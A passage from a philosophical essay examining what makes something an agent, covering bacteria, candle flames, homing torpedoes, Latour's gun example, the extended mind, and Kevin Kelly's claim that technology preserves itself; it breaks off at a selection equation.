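S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they interact. The agent can change some of these conditions, p, during a limited period, T. The diver, for example, changes them when she uses her legs to jump from solid ground into the air, and gravity then makes her fall. The first two equations treat the agent and the environment alike and could equally describe two pendulums on a beam, but the third applies only to the agent.

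The third condition is normativity, which means that what a system does can succeed or fail by the system's own standard. A planet doesn't meet this condition, because it can't fail to follow the law of gravity. Parkinson's tremors come from the person's own body, but they aren't actions, because they don't respond to any norm the person has. A system's norm can also be satisfied without the system acting. When a cat warms her kitten, the kitten gets what it needs, but the cat is the one acting.

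Barandiaran and colleagues apply all three conditions to a bacterium and conclude that it is an agent. The table adds a thermostat and a candle flame.

| Condition | Thermostat | Candle flame | Bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuality | No: its parts don't make or maintain one another | Partly: burning and melting sustain each other, but the flame doesn't make its wick or wax | Yes: it makes its own membrane and enzymes |
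| Interactional asymmetry | Arguable: it turns the heating on and off, but it isn't an individual in the required sense | Doubtful: it melts wax and draws in air, but does nothing different when it is about to go out | Yes: it changes how often it tumbles |
| Normativity | No: the set temperature matters to the people in the room | Hardly: a draught can put it out, but it can't try and fail to stay alight | Yes: it can fail to reach the food it needs |

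The flame comes closer to qualifying as an agent than enactivists would like. Barandiaran and colleagues' full definition requires an agent to change its interaction with the environment in a way that helps maintain some of its own processes. The flame changes what reaches it by melting wax, and so keeps itself burning.

Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity, which *The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) also uses, offers a way to exclude the flame. An adaptive system distinguishes changes that bring it closer to breaking down from changes that take it further away, and acts on the difference while it can still avoid breaking down. A flame is not adaptive in this sense, because it melts wax whether or not it is about to go out.

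The bacterium is a less secure example than the table suggests. Barandiaran and colleagues require its movement to depend on its metabolism. They also hold that a subsystem which follows a fixed norm, whatever state the rest of the agent is in, is an external constraint on the agent. But *E. coli* swims towards α-methylaspartate, which it can't use as food. By their standard, the receptors responsible look rather like a thermostat inside a self-maintaining cell. *E. coli* also has a receptor called Aer, which responds to changes in the cell's energy metabolism, so some of its swimming does meet their requirement.

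### From needs to goals

Moreno and Mossio's account of agency builds on closure of constraints. Some of a cell's constraints regulate its exchanges with its surroundings. One is the flagellum, the filament that drives a bacterium through water. Agency is what these constraints contribute to keeping the cell going. The goal of such activity is to maintain the whole organisation, and its norms are the conditions the organisation needs in order to exist.

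Fulda calls this a constitutive account, because it defines agency by how a system is physically organised, and raises two objections. One is that the account gives the wrong kind of explanation. When a cheetah chasing a gazelle turns left, its goal of catching the gazelle explains why it turns left, because it would have turned right if the gazelle had. We can't work out why it turns left from the fact that cheetahs must eat to survive.

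The other objection is that an organism can fail at many of its goals without dying. A bird that misses an insect will usually live to catch another. A supporter could answer that norms come in degrees, so each missed insect leaves the bird a little worse off. This answer works for food but not for mating. Mating kills male antechinuses, so its purpose can hardly come from what they need to survive.

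Fulda contrasts this with a dynamical account, which identifies goals by how an organism behaves. On this account, a goal is a state that the organism tends to reach in a wide range of circumstances by choosing among its possible responses to what its surroundings offer. What they offer depends on the organism. Glucose, for instance, is food only for organisms that can use it. The account explains the cheetah's turn, but it doesn't describe what inside an organism makes such behaviour possible.

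Fulda therefore proposes combining the two accounts, as physicists do with viscosity. They can use viscosity to explain how honey flows without mentioning its molecules, and separately explain how the molecules make honey viscous. Similarly, biologists could identify agents by their behaviour, and use closure of constraints to explain how a cell can behave that way.

This is a sensible division of labour for explaining behaviour, but it doesn't tell us whose goals they are. A guided missile also changes course when its target does. Fulda says the missile's goal comes from its designers, but we can't see that from its flight path. To distinguish the missile from the cheetah, we have to know how each is organised or where its goals came from. Fulda also expects that a bacterium would find another way to reach its food if one pathway failed, but *E. coli* without CheY doesn't.

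### Does staying alive mean staying the same?

In 2013, Friston claimed that autopoiesis follows from his analysis of systems with a steady state and a Markov blanket. Di Paolo and colleagues reply that he relied on a loose analogy between keeping a structure stable and producing it. For example, a marble in a shaken bowl keeps returning to the bottom, but it doesn't produce any part of itself.

Di Paolo and colleagues see a resemblance to a thought experiment that W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer in the study of feedback and control, described in 1962. In it, a large system with fixed laws runs until it settles down. We then divide it in two and call one half the organism and the other the environment. The "organism" will be very good at surviving whatever the "environment" does to it. But we chose where to divide the system, so this success doesn't show that we have found a real organism.

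The free energy derivation assumes a fixed list of variables and a fixed rule for how they change, and its original form also assumes a steady state. Di Paolo and colleagues' more fundamental objection is that organisms can change the variables, the constraints and even the rules. When a caterpillar becomes a butterfly, for example, the angle of its wings becomes one of the variables that describe its behaviour. What an organism becomes also depends on its history, which a description in terms of unchanging probabilities leaves out.

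A supporter could use more basic variables, such as the position of every molecule in the caterpillar and its surroundings. That list wouldn't have to change when the wings appeared. But the caterpillar exchanges molecules with its surroundings whenever it eats or breathes, so the same variables wouldn't always describe the caterpillar. Algorithms that follow a moving boundary may help with this. The path-based version of the principle also doesn't need a steady state, though it still needs a fixed rule. Di Paolo and colleagues don't rule out that a future version could succeed, and they accept that free energy models can be useful for particular sets of data.

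In *A Drive to Survive* (2025), Nave criticises the idea that surviving means keeping to the same "most likely" pattern of activity. Her earlier thesis uses the control centre for Britain's electricity grid to illustrate what this idea leaves out. The centre is partly automated. It monitors millions of sensors, forecasts demand and keeps the voltage close to 400 kilovolts. It depends to some extent on its own success, because it would eventually lose power in a long blackout. But its wires and chips would still be there, and it could resume work when the power returned. A cell without energy loses the parts it would need to start again. Nave concludes that bacteria, unlike the control centre, are responsible for their own existence.

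The contrast is real but less sharp than this suggests. *Bacillus subtilis* can turn itself into a spore, which survives for years with almost no metabolism and starts growing when nutrients return. Clinics can thaw human embryos that have spent decades in liquid nitrogen. Silicon chips eventually wear out. How quickly parts decay is a matter of degree and varies with the conditions. A clearer difference is that once a spore starts growing, it makes its own new parts, whereas engineers have to replace the control centre's parts until someone builds one that repairs itself.

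*What Drives the Brain?* (Chollat-Namy and Montévil, 2025) argues that closure need not share the steady state's fault, because it can mean more than an organisation keeping itself as it is. On this view, living systems also become partly disorganised, which lets them reorganise in ways that nobody could have specified in advance. That seems right about evolution and development, but it makes the organisational account harder to apply, because we then need to know which changes an organism survives and which replace it with something else. Biehl raised a similar question about Markov blankets.

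### The reply from active inference

Kiverstein and colleagues think it is too early to call the two approaches incompatible. They concede that free energy models apply to pendulums and governors, and that describing these as making inferences is "only a description". But they think adaptive active inference, in which a system compares possible futures, could model what enactivists mean by agency. They cite a simulation in which an artificial agent used this method to learn to move up a chemical gradient.

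To account for history, Kiverstein and colleagues appeal to metastable systems, which keep forming and dissolving patterns of activity. On average, such a system returns to the neighbourhood of certain states, but it never settles into any of them, so what it does next can depend on its earlier states. They believe that active inference can model such systems, though as far as they know nobody has yet built the models.

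This answers only part of the objection. A metastable system could move endlessly among patterns without gaining any new variables, so it might be more like a caterpillar that keeps changing its behaviour than one that becomes a butterfly. The simulation also doesn't explain where goals come from. The simulated agent's preference for moving up the gradient came from the researchers' model, and moving up didn't affect whether the agent continued to exist.

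Kiverstein and colleagues largely accept this last point. They say the free energy principle needs enactivism to explain why anything matters to an agent, while enactivism needs the principle to express its ideas mathematically. If so, the principle might describe how a system pursues goals but would not by itself show that the goals are its own.

### Four conditions that don't form a ladder

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, try to give the organisational approach a more exact form. They distinguish four conditions that other writers often run together:

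- Autonomy: the system regenerates its own constraints while taking in matter from outside.
- Goal-directedness: it tends to maintain the conditions it needs to remain viable.
- Agency: it changes its interaction with the environment in anticipation of what might happen.
- Open-endedness: it can rebuild the variables, the ways of sensing and acting, and the norms that determine what will count as viable for it in future.

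Open-endedness includes the kind of change that Di Paolo and colleagues think the free energy principle leaves out. López-Díaz and Gershenson treat Markov blankets and active inference as modelling tools for use once we know how a system is organised.

López-Díaz and Gershenson arrange types of organisation in a partial order, in which some types rank above others but some pairs have no ranking. They start with a diagram of a self-producing cell and delete some of the relations between its components. One diagram ranks below another if deleting relations from the second produces the first. If two diagrams lack different relations, there may be no ranking between them.

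This suits the evidence better than a single scale of agency. We can say that a cell has everything a simpler chemical network has and more, without deciding whether a dog is more of an agent than a route planner. López-Díaz and Gershenson also deny that the order shows the stages in which life evolved.

Their main argument is less convincing. A cell's constraints decay and regenerate at different speeds, and they claim that a closed organisation which unfolds over time in this way already has a primitive form of anticipation. A cell must replace a slowly made protein before the old copies run out, but it could do this by making the protein at a constant rate, without registering anything about the future. Better evidence of anticipation would be that the cell changes what it does when something in its surroundings reliably signals a coming change, as *E. coli* does when it turns down its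 genes for respiration in response to warmth. López-Díaz and Gershenson list anticipation among the signatures that experimenters should look for, but they describe the list as provisional.

### Is survival the only source of goals?

Even a bacterium can need something without having it as a goal. A bacterium will die without food and a flame will go out without oxygen, so we can say what each needs to continue. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that there is something the organism ought to do for its own sake, and they quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who calls existing the "intrinsic goal" of metabolism. But this assumes that continuing to exist is good for the organism, which is part of what we wanted to explain.

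Enactivists could answer that the organism, unlike the flame, regulates itself in ways that keep it alive. This does make it more natural to say that the organism has a goal. But natural selection also explains why organisms regulate themselves, and on that explanation survival matters only as a means to reproduction. That explanation would also fit the male antechinus.

People are a greater difficulty, because a woman on hunger strike has a goal that is plainly her own and may kill her. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for such cases because they think life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. Patterns of brain activity, habits and social practices could also form self-sustaining networks with norms of their own. In one version of this, which Kiverstein and colleagues call sensorimotor autonomy, patterns of perceiving and acting keep one another going. A robot without a metabolism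 might then have goals of its own if its habits sustained themselves in the right way.

Including self-sustaining habits makes the enactivist account more plausible for people but much less restrictive. Smoking is such a habit, since each cigarette helps to bring on the craving for the next, but a smoker who is desperate to give up might strongly deny that the habit is her own. A bank run also sustains itself, because people withdrawing their money frighten others into doing the same, but we don't think the run has a goal of continuing. Enactivists need to explain which self-sustaining patterns produce goals, and whose goals they are. If they restrict the account to metabolism, it can't explain the goals of a hunger striker, who acts against her own metabolic needs, and if they extend it to every self-sustaining pattern, it implies that a bank run has goals.

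A goal that somebody else put into a system can still be the system's own. Farmers bred border collies to herd sheep, though a collie doesn't need to herd anything to survive. A collie that has never seen a farm may still try to round up children in a park, whether or not anyone wants it to. The tendency now seems to be the dog's own, even though it came from the breeders' purposes.

If a drug made a woman indestructible, so that her body no longer needed food, air or repair, she would lose many of her reasons to act, but she could still want her daughter to be happy. An enactivist might reply that she could only have come to love her daughter by first living as a vulnerable creature. That may be true of how she acquired the goal, but she could keep it after she stopped being vulnerable.

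## Is a tool an agent, part of an agent, or neither?

Like a border collie, a torpedo that homes in on ships has a goal that people gave it. It is less clear whether this goal belongs to the torpedo or only to the navy that fires it. A hammer doesn't pursue anything, but some writers say even simple tools act, because they change what people do. Others say a tool in skilled hands becomes part of the person using it.

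### A machine that corrects its course

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device for aiming anti-aircraft guns. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, they wanted it to predict where an aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. The work led to a short paper with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), which helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. In it, the three classify behaviour without looking inside the things that behave, and conclude that some machines have purposes.

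Rosenblueth and colleagues call an object's behaviour active if the object itself supplies the energy for it. Active behaviour is purposeful if we can interpret it as directed at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation to another object or event. A hammer's behaviour isn't active, because the energy of the blow comes from the carpenter's arm. A clock runs on its own store of energy, but its movement isn't directed at a final condition. Someone can use a gun for a purpose, but can also fire it at random. By contrast, they call a torpedo that seeks its target "intrinsically purposeful".

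The torpedo differs from the gun in using negative feedback, which means that its remaining error controls what it does next. Suppose that the target is 20 degrees to the left of its course, and that at each correction it turns by g times the error it measures. The error that remains is then

new error = (1 − g) × old error

If g is 0.5, the error falls from 20 degrees to 10, then 5, then 2.5. If g is 2.5, the torpedo overshoots, pointing 30 degrees too far to the left, then 45 degrees too far to the right, and it misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this failure to the movements of people with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. Based on this comparison with machines, they suggest that the cerebellum's main job is to control feedback.

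Their premises are that whether behaviour is purposeful depends only on how a thing's output relates to its input, and that a homing torpedo and an animal chasing its prey are alike in this respect. Rosenblueth and Wiener repeated the argument in 1950 with an example that *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes, in which a car follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls replaced the driver.

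The second premise is plausible for simple pursuits, but the first has a problem. In 1943, Allied ships began towing noisy decoys to draw off German torpedoes that steered by sound. If such a torpedo hits a decoy, we could say it was trying to reach a ship and failed, or it was trying to reach the loudest noise and succeeded. Its input and output are the same on both interpretations. The navy that fired it would call this a failure, but only because the navy wanted to sink a ship.

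Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that their definition is vague, but they think our own actions show that purposes are real. When you pick up a glass of water, you choose to drink, but you don't choose which muscles to use. They call the purpose of a voluntary act a physiological fact. Even if they are right, this fact is about what happens inside a person, which their method was supposed to leave out.

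### Carrying out a purpose and having one

The philosopher Hans Jonas replied that the cyberneticists had confused carrying out a purpose with having one. He accepted that feedback between sense organs and muscles explains how an animal guides its movements, but he thought the animal moves only because something matters to it. It needs food to stay alive, and it feels hunger. The torpedo has counterparts to sense organs and muscles, but it has no need that reaching the ship would satisfy, so the purpose it carries out belongs to someone else.

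According to *Naturalized Teleology* (2023), Jonas based his argument that purpose is real on phenomenology, the study of experience from the first-person point of view, rather than on scientific explanation. This makes his argument strongest for people, who know what it is like to want something, fairly strong for dogs, and much weaker for bacteria. If we know about purposes only through experience, we need some reason to think that a bacterium has experiences or can have purposes without them.

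The torpedo blows up when it reaches the ship, but that doesn't rule out reaching the ship as the torpedo's own goal. A honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal, and we don't conclude that defending the hive was somebody else's goal.

Nicholson (2013), in *Organisms*, distinguishes a system's own purposes from assigned ones without appealing to experience. He calls organisms intrinsically purposive, because they act to maintain their own organisation, and machines extrinsically purposive. His reply to Rosenblueth and colleagues has two premises, that a system's purposiveness depends on the internal organisation that causes its behaviour, and that a system acts on its own behalf only if that organisation maintains itself.

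To support the first premise, he describes Jacques de Vaucanson's eighteenth-century mechanical duck. It swallowed grain and later excreted, and physiologists took it seriously in their debates about digestion. After Vaucanson died, an examination showed that the grain never passed through the duck, and that someone had loaded it with fake excrement before each show.

A cyberneticist could fairly answer that the physiologists should have done more tests, since the duck's behaviour would have exposed it as a fake if they had fed it dyed grain. But more tests on the torpedo would show exactly which sounds attract it, not whether hitting a decoy counts as a failure.

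Nicholson can explain why *E. coli* fails by its own standard when it swims towards α-methylaspartate, which is useless to it. The bacterium needs food, whereas the torpedo doesn't need ships for anything. He adds that torpedoes and thermostats, unlike organisms, still exist when they are switched off. Dormant spores and hunger strikers raise the same difficulties for his account as for the enactivist one.

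The same distinction applies to functions. Nicholson thinks a machine as a whole has a function, while an organism has none and only its parts do. He quotes Peter McLaughlin's comparison between an elephant's heart, which pumps blood for the good of the elephant, and the pump in an air conditioner, which moves cooling fluid for the good of the owner. Farmers can give an animal such as a sheepdog a function, but the animal still acts for itself as well.

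Nicholson would accept that a cell built from scratch by biologists acted on its own behalf if it then produced and repaired itself, so his objection to machines isn't that they are artificial. The torpedo behaves purposefully in the sense of the 1943 paper, but we have no good reason to say that the purpose is its own. The hammer has no purpose of its own and doesn't behave purposefully in the 1943 sense either.

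### The gun and the gunman

Some writers think artefacts can act even if they have no purposes. Kroes and Verbeek, in *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*, trace this view to the idea that artefacts influence people too actively to count as passive instruments.

The best-known example comes from the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who rejected both the American slogan "Guns don't kill people, people kill people" and the opposite view, that the gun does the killing. Suppose an angry man wants only to hurt someone. Once he has a gun, he may want to kill. Holding the gun has changed the man, and the gun has changed too, since it is no longer lying in a drawer. Latour concluded that the actor is the man and the gun combined, rather than either one alone.

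This relies on a very broad idea of an actor as anything that makes a difference to what happens. Latour also discussed devices that take over people's jobs, such as a spring that closes a door in place of a porter, or a traffic light that replaces a police officer. If we left such things out, we couldn't explain why people drive and walk as they do.

Peter-Paul Verbeek's main example is the ultrasound scan during pregnancy, which can show that a fetus may have a serious condition. The parents then have to decide whether to continue the pregnancy. Before scans existed, parents didn't face this decision, and now even refusing a scan is a choice. Verbeek holds that moral agency is spread across people and technologies, because the decision wouldn't have taken the form it did without both, but he doesn't claim that the scanner deliberates.

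These examples show that artefacts affect what people do and even what they want, but this counts as acting only if making a difference is enough. By that standard, ice on a road also acts, because it affects what drivers do. This sense of "actor" is about as broad as the old alchemical sense of "agent", which included substances such as vinegar.

The German sociologists Werner Rammert and Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer kept Latour's broad sense of agency but made it the lowest of three levels. At the first level, something causes effects. At the second, it could also have acted differently. At the third, it acts on intentions, or at least we can explain what it does by ascribing intentions to it. They applied the levels to people as well as machines, since much of what people do is routine and involves little choice.

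Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, writing about software, proposed stricter criteria in 2004. An agent must be interactive, meaning that it and its environment can affect each other. It must be autonomous, which for them means only that it can change its state without an immediate outside cause. It must also be adaptable, meaning that its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state. They class a pendulum as autonomous but neither interactive nor adaptable.

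| Criterion | Hammer | Homing torpedo |
|---|---|---|
| Causes effects | Yes | Yes |
| Could do something else | No | In a weak sense: it turns left or right depending on what it detects |
| Acts on intentions | No | Only if it is enough that ascribing them helps us predict it |
| Interactive | Barely: it drives in the nail and the nail stops it | Yes |
| Autonomous in Floridi and Sanders's sense | No | Yes: it can keep searching when it detects nothing |
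| Adaptable | No | Not if its steering rule is fixed |

So a torpedo with a fixed steering rule isn't an agent for Floridi and Sanders, though one that learned from its mistakes might be. They accept that the answer depends on how much detail we include, as it did for Kagan and colleagues' modified memristor. Floridi and Sanders give the example of a machine made of matchboxes and beads that learns to play noughts and crosses. Its rule for choosing moves changes if we look only at its games, but not if we include the instructions for adding and removing beads.

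Floridi and Sanders also say that an agent is a moral agent if it can do moral good or harm, whether or not it has a mind. They compare such agents to rescue dogs, which people praise for saving lives even though the dogs treat it as a game and nobody holds them morally responsible. Most philosophers mean more than this by "moral agent", so much of the disagreement with Floridi and Sanders is about what the term means.

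### Agency, moral agency and responsibility

Critics of these proposals deny different things. An argument that tools aren't moral agents or can't be responsible leaves open whether they are agents of a simpler sort. A bacterium, for example, may be an agent even though we don't blame it for an infection.

Joseph Pitt comes closest to defending the slogan about guns, in a chapter of Kroes and Verbeek's collection. His main claim is that artefacts can't contain values, because a value is a person's endorsement of a state of affairs, and this endorsement motivates the person to bring it about. He discusses the story that Robert Moses, a New York official, ordered low bridges over a road to Long Island so that buses couldn't take people from the inner city to the beaches. Historians dispute the story, but Pitt argues that even if it is true, the plans for the bridges contain only measurements,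 and nobody could point to Moses's prejudice in them.

That argument is weak, because many facts about a thing aren't visible in it. You can't find the price of a house by examining its bricks. Pitt adds that so many people's decisions shape an artefact that we couldn't single out one value as the one it embodies. But hundreds of legislators with different motives can pass a law that plainly favours landlords.

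Whether artefacts embody values is also a separate question from whether they act, since a statue might embody a city's pride without doing anything. On whether artefacts act, Pitt says only that guns don't do anything by themselves, although he grants that people rarely kill with their bare hands. This denies the gun agency, and therefore moral agency and responsibility. His claim is true of a gun or a hammer but not of a torpedo, which does a great deal by itself after somebody has launched it.

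Christian Illies and Anthonie Meijers also deny that artefacts are agents, but they explain more of what Latour and Verbeek noticed. They describe a person's "action scheme", which is the set of actions open to them in a situation, together with how attractive each one is. Without a gun, Latour's angry man could shout, leave or throw a punch. The gun adds the option of shooting, which may be more attractive to him than punching because it is easier and he is less likely to get hurt. He still makes the choice and is responsible for it, but the people who made the gun available are also responsible for the options they gave him.

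This is the best objection, because it accounts for nearly everything in Latour's example without treating the gun as an actor. Latour could reply that the gun changes the man's desires as well as his options, but the desires are still the man's, and only he can act on them.

Martin Peterson and Andreas Spahn, writing about moral agency and responsibility, argue against Verbeek that artefacts such as bridges, word processors and bombs can't be moral agents or even parts of moral agents. On their view, an artefact can affect how we judge an action, because a bomb does more damage than a stone, but it is still a neutral tool with at most instrumental value. They think that even Illies and Meijers give artefacts too much moral significance. Their conclusion about moral agency is persuasive, since influencing a decision is different from making one, and a snowstorm can also force people to decide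 something. But it doesn't settle whether a homing torpedo has the kind of minimal agency that some people ascribe to bacteria.

Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman, also writing in Kroes and Verbeek's collection, separate three meanings of "agent": anything that helps to cause an outcome; someone who acts for somebody else, as an estate agent does; and someone who thinks, decides and acts for reasons. On the traditional view, the third kind of agency makes morality possible. Johnson and Noorman accept that artefacts can be agents in the first sense and, metaphorically, in the second. But they object to treating either sense as if it were the third, and deny that either makes an artefact a moral agent.

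They also worry about responsibility. Johnson's refrigerator seems to keep its temperature steady by itself, but it works only because she plugs it in and pays the bill, and because the power company's staff go to work. If we call the refrigerator an agent, we may forget about these people, just as we may forget the people who build, load and fire a torpedo if we call it an agent. This is a good reason to be careful about the word, but it doesn't show that the refrigerator isn't an agent. A surgeon also depends on nurses, electricity and a hospital, and she still acts when she operates.

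### Where does a person with a cane end?

A tool that isn't an agent might still be part of one. A blind woman who uses a cane well seems to feel the kerb at its tip rather than the handle against her palm. We could therefore regard the cane as something she senses or as part of what she senses with.

A Markov blanket is supposed to mark where an agent ends, but we can draw one that leaves out the woman's cane or one that includes it. If we put the boundary at the nerve endings in her hand, they screen off her brain from the cane and the kerb. If we put it at the tip of the cane, the tip screens off her brain, her hand and the rest of the cane from the kerb. Both boundaries can meet the mathematical condition, at least approximately, so we can't use that condition to decide which one is hers.

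The philosopher Jakob Hohwy thinks the mind's boundary stays at the nervous system. Andy Clark's *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* quotes him as saying that the mind begins where the senses deliver their input and ends where the brain delivers its predictions about movement, mainly in the spinal cord. On this view, a cane is outside the mind, and so are the hand's bones and muscles. Clark replies that people have many Markov blankets, one inside another, and that these blankets change as people learn to use new things.

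In a 1998 paper, Clark and David Chalmers imagined a man called Otto, who has a poor memory and writes what he needs to know in a notebook. They argued that the notebook plays the same part in his life that memory plays in other people's, so its contents can count among his beliefs.

Hohwy objects that a notebook doesn't seem to do anything to reduce prediction error, which on his view is what minds do. Clark answers with imaginary aliens whose brains store some memories as fixed images. The images do nothing until the aliens need them, but we would still count them as part of the aliens' minds. He also mentions birds that swallow stones to grind up their food. The stones are inert, yet they help keep the birds alive. These examples show that a part needn't do what the whole does, but they don't settle whether Otto's notebook is a part of his mind. Someone who thinks that minds stop at the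 skin could agree that the images are part of the aliens' minds and still deny that the notebook is part of Otto's.

Hohwy also objects that a tool may reduce prediction error only briefly, as when a man uses a gun to shoot a tiger. Over the long run, Hohwy thinks, the system that keeps gathering evidence for its own existence is most likely to be the ordinary biological organism. Clark replies that organisms don't have fixed boundaries over the long run either, since a caterpillar becomes a butterfly. Hohwy's test gives a sensible answer about the gun, but it is less clear that it excludes a cochlear implant or a pair of spectacles that someone has worn for fifty years. The test also puts the boundary around the whole organism, including parts outside the nervous system such as the heart, so the boundary of the mind and the boundary of the living agent may be different.

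Hohwy also finds it unattractive that Otto would both have beliefs about the notebook and be partly made of it. There would then be two overlapping agents, one with the notebook and one without. Clark responds by treating a person as a process that keeps rebuilding its boundary. The woman's cane is part of how she gathers evidence while she is using it, but becomes an object she has to find if she drops it.

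This avoids having two agents. But Clark says that no blanket is privileged in itself, and that which one matters depends on what we want to explain. A surgeon may care about the boundary at the skin, and someone teaching the woman to cross a road may care about the one at the tip of the cane. If Clark is right, Markov blankets don't show that the cane is really part of her.

Clark himself makes a similar point about an experiment by Havas and colleagues, who used Botox to stiffen people's faces and found that this slowed their reading of emotional sentences. Facial movements therefore seem to help people understand such sentences, but they could be part of the understanding or only an input to it. Clark notes that asking whether the face is inside the mind's Markov blanket is just another way of asking the same question.

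### Parts of agents

Even if Clark is right that the cane becomes part of the woman, it doesn't follow that the cane is an agent, because parts often lack what the whole has. The stones in a bird's gizzard help it digest food without digesting anything themselves. Similarly, Nicholson thinks organs resemble machines because they serve the organism and depend on it for their maintenance. A heart is clearly part of an agent, but Bourrat and Barron's test suggested that any goals belong to the animal.

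The same reasoning applies to the gun. In Kroes and Verbeek's collection, Allan Hanson discusses composite agency theory, which holds that an action is done by whatever combination of people and things is needed to accomplish it. Even if the man and the gun did the shooting together, we would need another argument to show that the gun was an agent. It would also be odd to divide the blame between them, since only the man could have chosen not to shoot.

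If bacteria are agents, then some parts of agents are agents. Each bacterium in a person's gut takes in food and maintains itself, and it would be an agent for the same reasons if it lived in a pond, so living inside a person doesn't contribute to its agency.

A guide dog makes the difference clearer, because it can do much of what a cane does. The woman can use either to find the kerb, and either could be part of the larger system that gets her across the road. But the dog gets hungry and tired, and trainers teach it to disobey if she tells it to walk into traffic. It may also come looking for her if she loses hold of it, whereas a dropped cane will lie on the pavement until somebody picks it up.

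## Can a tool or a technology preserve itself?

A dropped cane does nothing to get itself picked up. But tools often outlast their users, and people have had some kind of hammer since the Stone Age. Some writers conclude that technologies preserve themselves much as living things do. Whether they are right depends on what "preserve itself" means, and the phrase has at least four meanings.

### Four meanings of self-preservation

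A rock preserves itself only in the sense that it lasts. Granite wears away slowly, so a granite rock will still be there next year, but it does nothing to make this happen.

A hammer lasts partly because people repair it. When the handle splits, the carpenter fits a new one, and she can replace the head as well. Eventually none of the original material may be left. The same is true of a cell that has replaced its molecules, except that the cell made the replacements itself.

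A robot vacuum cleaner acts to keep itself working when it drives back to its charger on a low battery, but it doesn't use the energy to make new parts for itself, such as wheels. A bacterium also acts to keep itself working when it swims towards food, and it uses the food to build new receptors and filaments, with which it finds more food.

| Case | Does it last? | Do others keep it in repair? | Does it act to stay in working order? | Does it remake the parts that act? |
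|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Yes, often for millions of years | No | No | No |
| Candle flame | For a few hours | People supply the candle and can relight it | No | No |
| Hammer | For decades | Yes | No | No |
| Governor | For years | Yes | No: it regulates the engine, not its own condition | No |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | For years | Yes: its owner replaces brushes and batteries | Yes | No |
| Bacterium | Often for less than an hour before it divides | Not usually | Yes | Yes |
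| Person | For decades | Partly: doctors help | Yes | Yes, for the most part |

Supporters of the free energy principle tend to slide from one of these meanings to another when they say that a system gathers evidence for its own existence. In the Bayesian sense, strong evidence is just low surprisal. Suppose that a rock, a hammer, a vacuum cleaner and a bacterium are each in their usual condition 99% of the time and in some other condition 1% of the time. The average surprisal of each is then

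−(0.99 × ln 0.99) − (0.01 × ln 0.01) = 0.056 nats

As with the egg in the spoon, this number would be the same whether the thing maintained itself, its owner maintained it, or it needed no maintenance.

Saying that the thing "gathers" this evidence suggests that it acts to stay in working order. Kirchhoff and colleagues made a stronger claim about any system with a Markov blanket, that it generates itself. Each claim needs its own support. Adaptive active inference could provide some for the first, since a system that compares possible futures can act to avoid a breakdown. It doesn't support the second, because even a vacuum cleaner that planned its day perfectly wouldn't make its own wheels.

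*Mortal Computation* (2023), a proposal for computers modelled on living things, treats these abilities as separate parts of a design. One layer would keep internal variables near their set points, and a predictive layer above it would adjust those set points as the environment changed. The machine would also need processes of replication and growth to produce itself continuously without outside help. A machine with only the two layers could still depend on an engineer for spare parts.

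### Hammers need saws

The technology writer Kevin Kelly says that technology as a whole wants to preserve itself, though he agrees that a single object doesn't want anything. In Radiolab's *What Does Technology Want?* (2010), the presenter Robert Krulwich tells him that a spoon wants whatever the person holding it wants. Kelly replies that he means all the spoons, telephones, factories and roads together, along with the people who use them. He calls this system the technium, and says it wants things only in the way a plant leaning towards the light wants light. The Common Reader's *The Technium, and how Kevin Kelly Changed His Mind* quotes him calling it "a persistent system with agency" that wants "to perpetuate itself".

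Kelly's argument starts from the way technologies depend on one another. In a passage quoted on organism.earth, he points out that people need saws to cut hammer handles and hammers to pound saw blades. He thinks the whole system gained a little autonomy as such loops multiplied. In *What Technology Wants*, he counts self-repair, self-defence, self-maintenance, control of one's own goals and self-improvement as signs of autonomy, and grants that no technology shows all of them. Drones can steer themselves for hours but can't repair themselves, while communication networks can repair themselves but don't reproduce.

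Hammers and saws help to produce each other, as a cell's enzymes and membrane do, but only when someone uses them. If we locked a hundred hammers and a hundred saws in a shed, they would never produce another hammer, however much wood and steel we left with them. The system remakes its own parts only if we include the carpenter, as Kelly does, and it then does so because it contains people who want hammers and know how to make them. A system can contain agents without being one itself, as Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) say of ecosystems in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*

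In *Ratcheting Up Autonomy*, a post on his blog The Technium, Kelly observes that societies very rarely give up a working technology without replacing it with something better. One exception he discusses is Greek fire, a Byzantine weapon that burned on water. The rarity of such exceptions is evidence that technologies last. But people drop a tool once they have a better one, as we would expect if they keep tools for their own purposes, and this counts against the idea that technologies preserve themselves.

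Next Nature's *Humans are the sex organs of technology* (2008) presents another of Kelly's arguments. Technology makes people wealthier and gives them more leisure to consume, which leads to more technology. Kelly thinks a system with its own agenda would develop this kind of feedback loop. Perhaps it would, but a bank run also reinforces itself, and we explain it by what the depositors want, not by an agenda of its own.

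ArtsJournal (2010) objects that Kelly's way of talking hides people's choices. Kelly had asked why solar cells weren't improving as fast as computer chips, and answered that chips gain from being made smaller while our need for energy doesn't shrink. ArtsJournal replies that people chose which industry to invest in. Physics limits what investment can achieve, but people still have to invest. Solar panels have since become far cheaper, after governments subsidised them and manufacturers built more factories.

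### Product lines and replicators

One could make a similar claim about a product line, such as Nvidia's graphics chips from the P100 to the H100, or OpenAI's language models from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. If anything that remains statistically distinct from its surroundings is an agent, a product line may be one too. Companies withdraw models that do badly, as Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay, and build on those that do well. Over several generations, the models suit people better and people rely on them more, so the product line can look as if it is making itself indispensable.

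Biologists' standard equation for selection describes the same pattern in hammers:

p′ = p × w₁ / [p × w₁ + (1 − p) × w₂]

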